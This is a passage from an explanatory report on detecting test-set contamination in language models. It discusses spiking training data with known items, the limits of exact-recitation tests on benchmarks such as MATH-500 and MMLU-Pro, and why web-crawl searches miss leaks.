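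A developer could better estimate the effect of leaks by leaking some questions on purpose. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes inserting a known set of test items and using the model's behaviour on them to estimate how much other leaks have raised its score. The Hubble models make it possible to check such estimates, because each contaminated model has a matching model trained without the contamination.

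### When no leaked questions turn up

A result of 0% means only that the model produced no complete match in that test. All four models scored 0% on MATH-500, but ERNIE reproduced 2% of the questions without the exact reference answer. MATH-500 is also a selection from a larger set of problems, so a model trained on the full set might continue with a problem that is not among the 500.

The settings can also hide leaks. On MMLU-Pro, where questions can have ten options, the models could write only 256 tokens, enough for very few complete questions. If a developer had shuffled the test questions among other documents, one question would no longer cue the next. The strict matching rule also excludes paraphrases and translations.

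Searching public web text does not reliably show whether a model was trained on a test's questions either. HumanEval was almost absent from the crawls that Xu and colleagues searched, yet ERNIE could recite nearly all of it. A third of ARC-Challenge's questions were in DCLM-baseline, but none of the four models recited more than 2.7% of the benchmark's questions. A developer can search its own training data, including fine-tuning data, but an exact search would still miss reworded questions.
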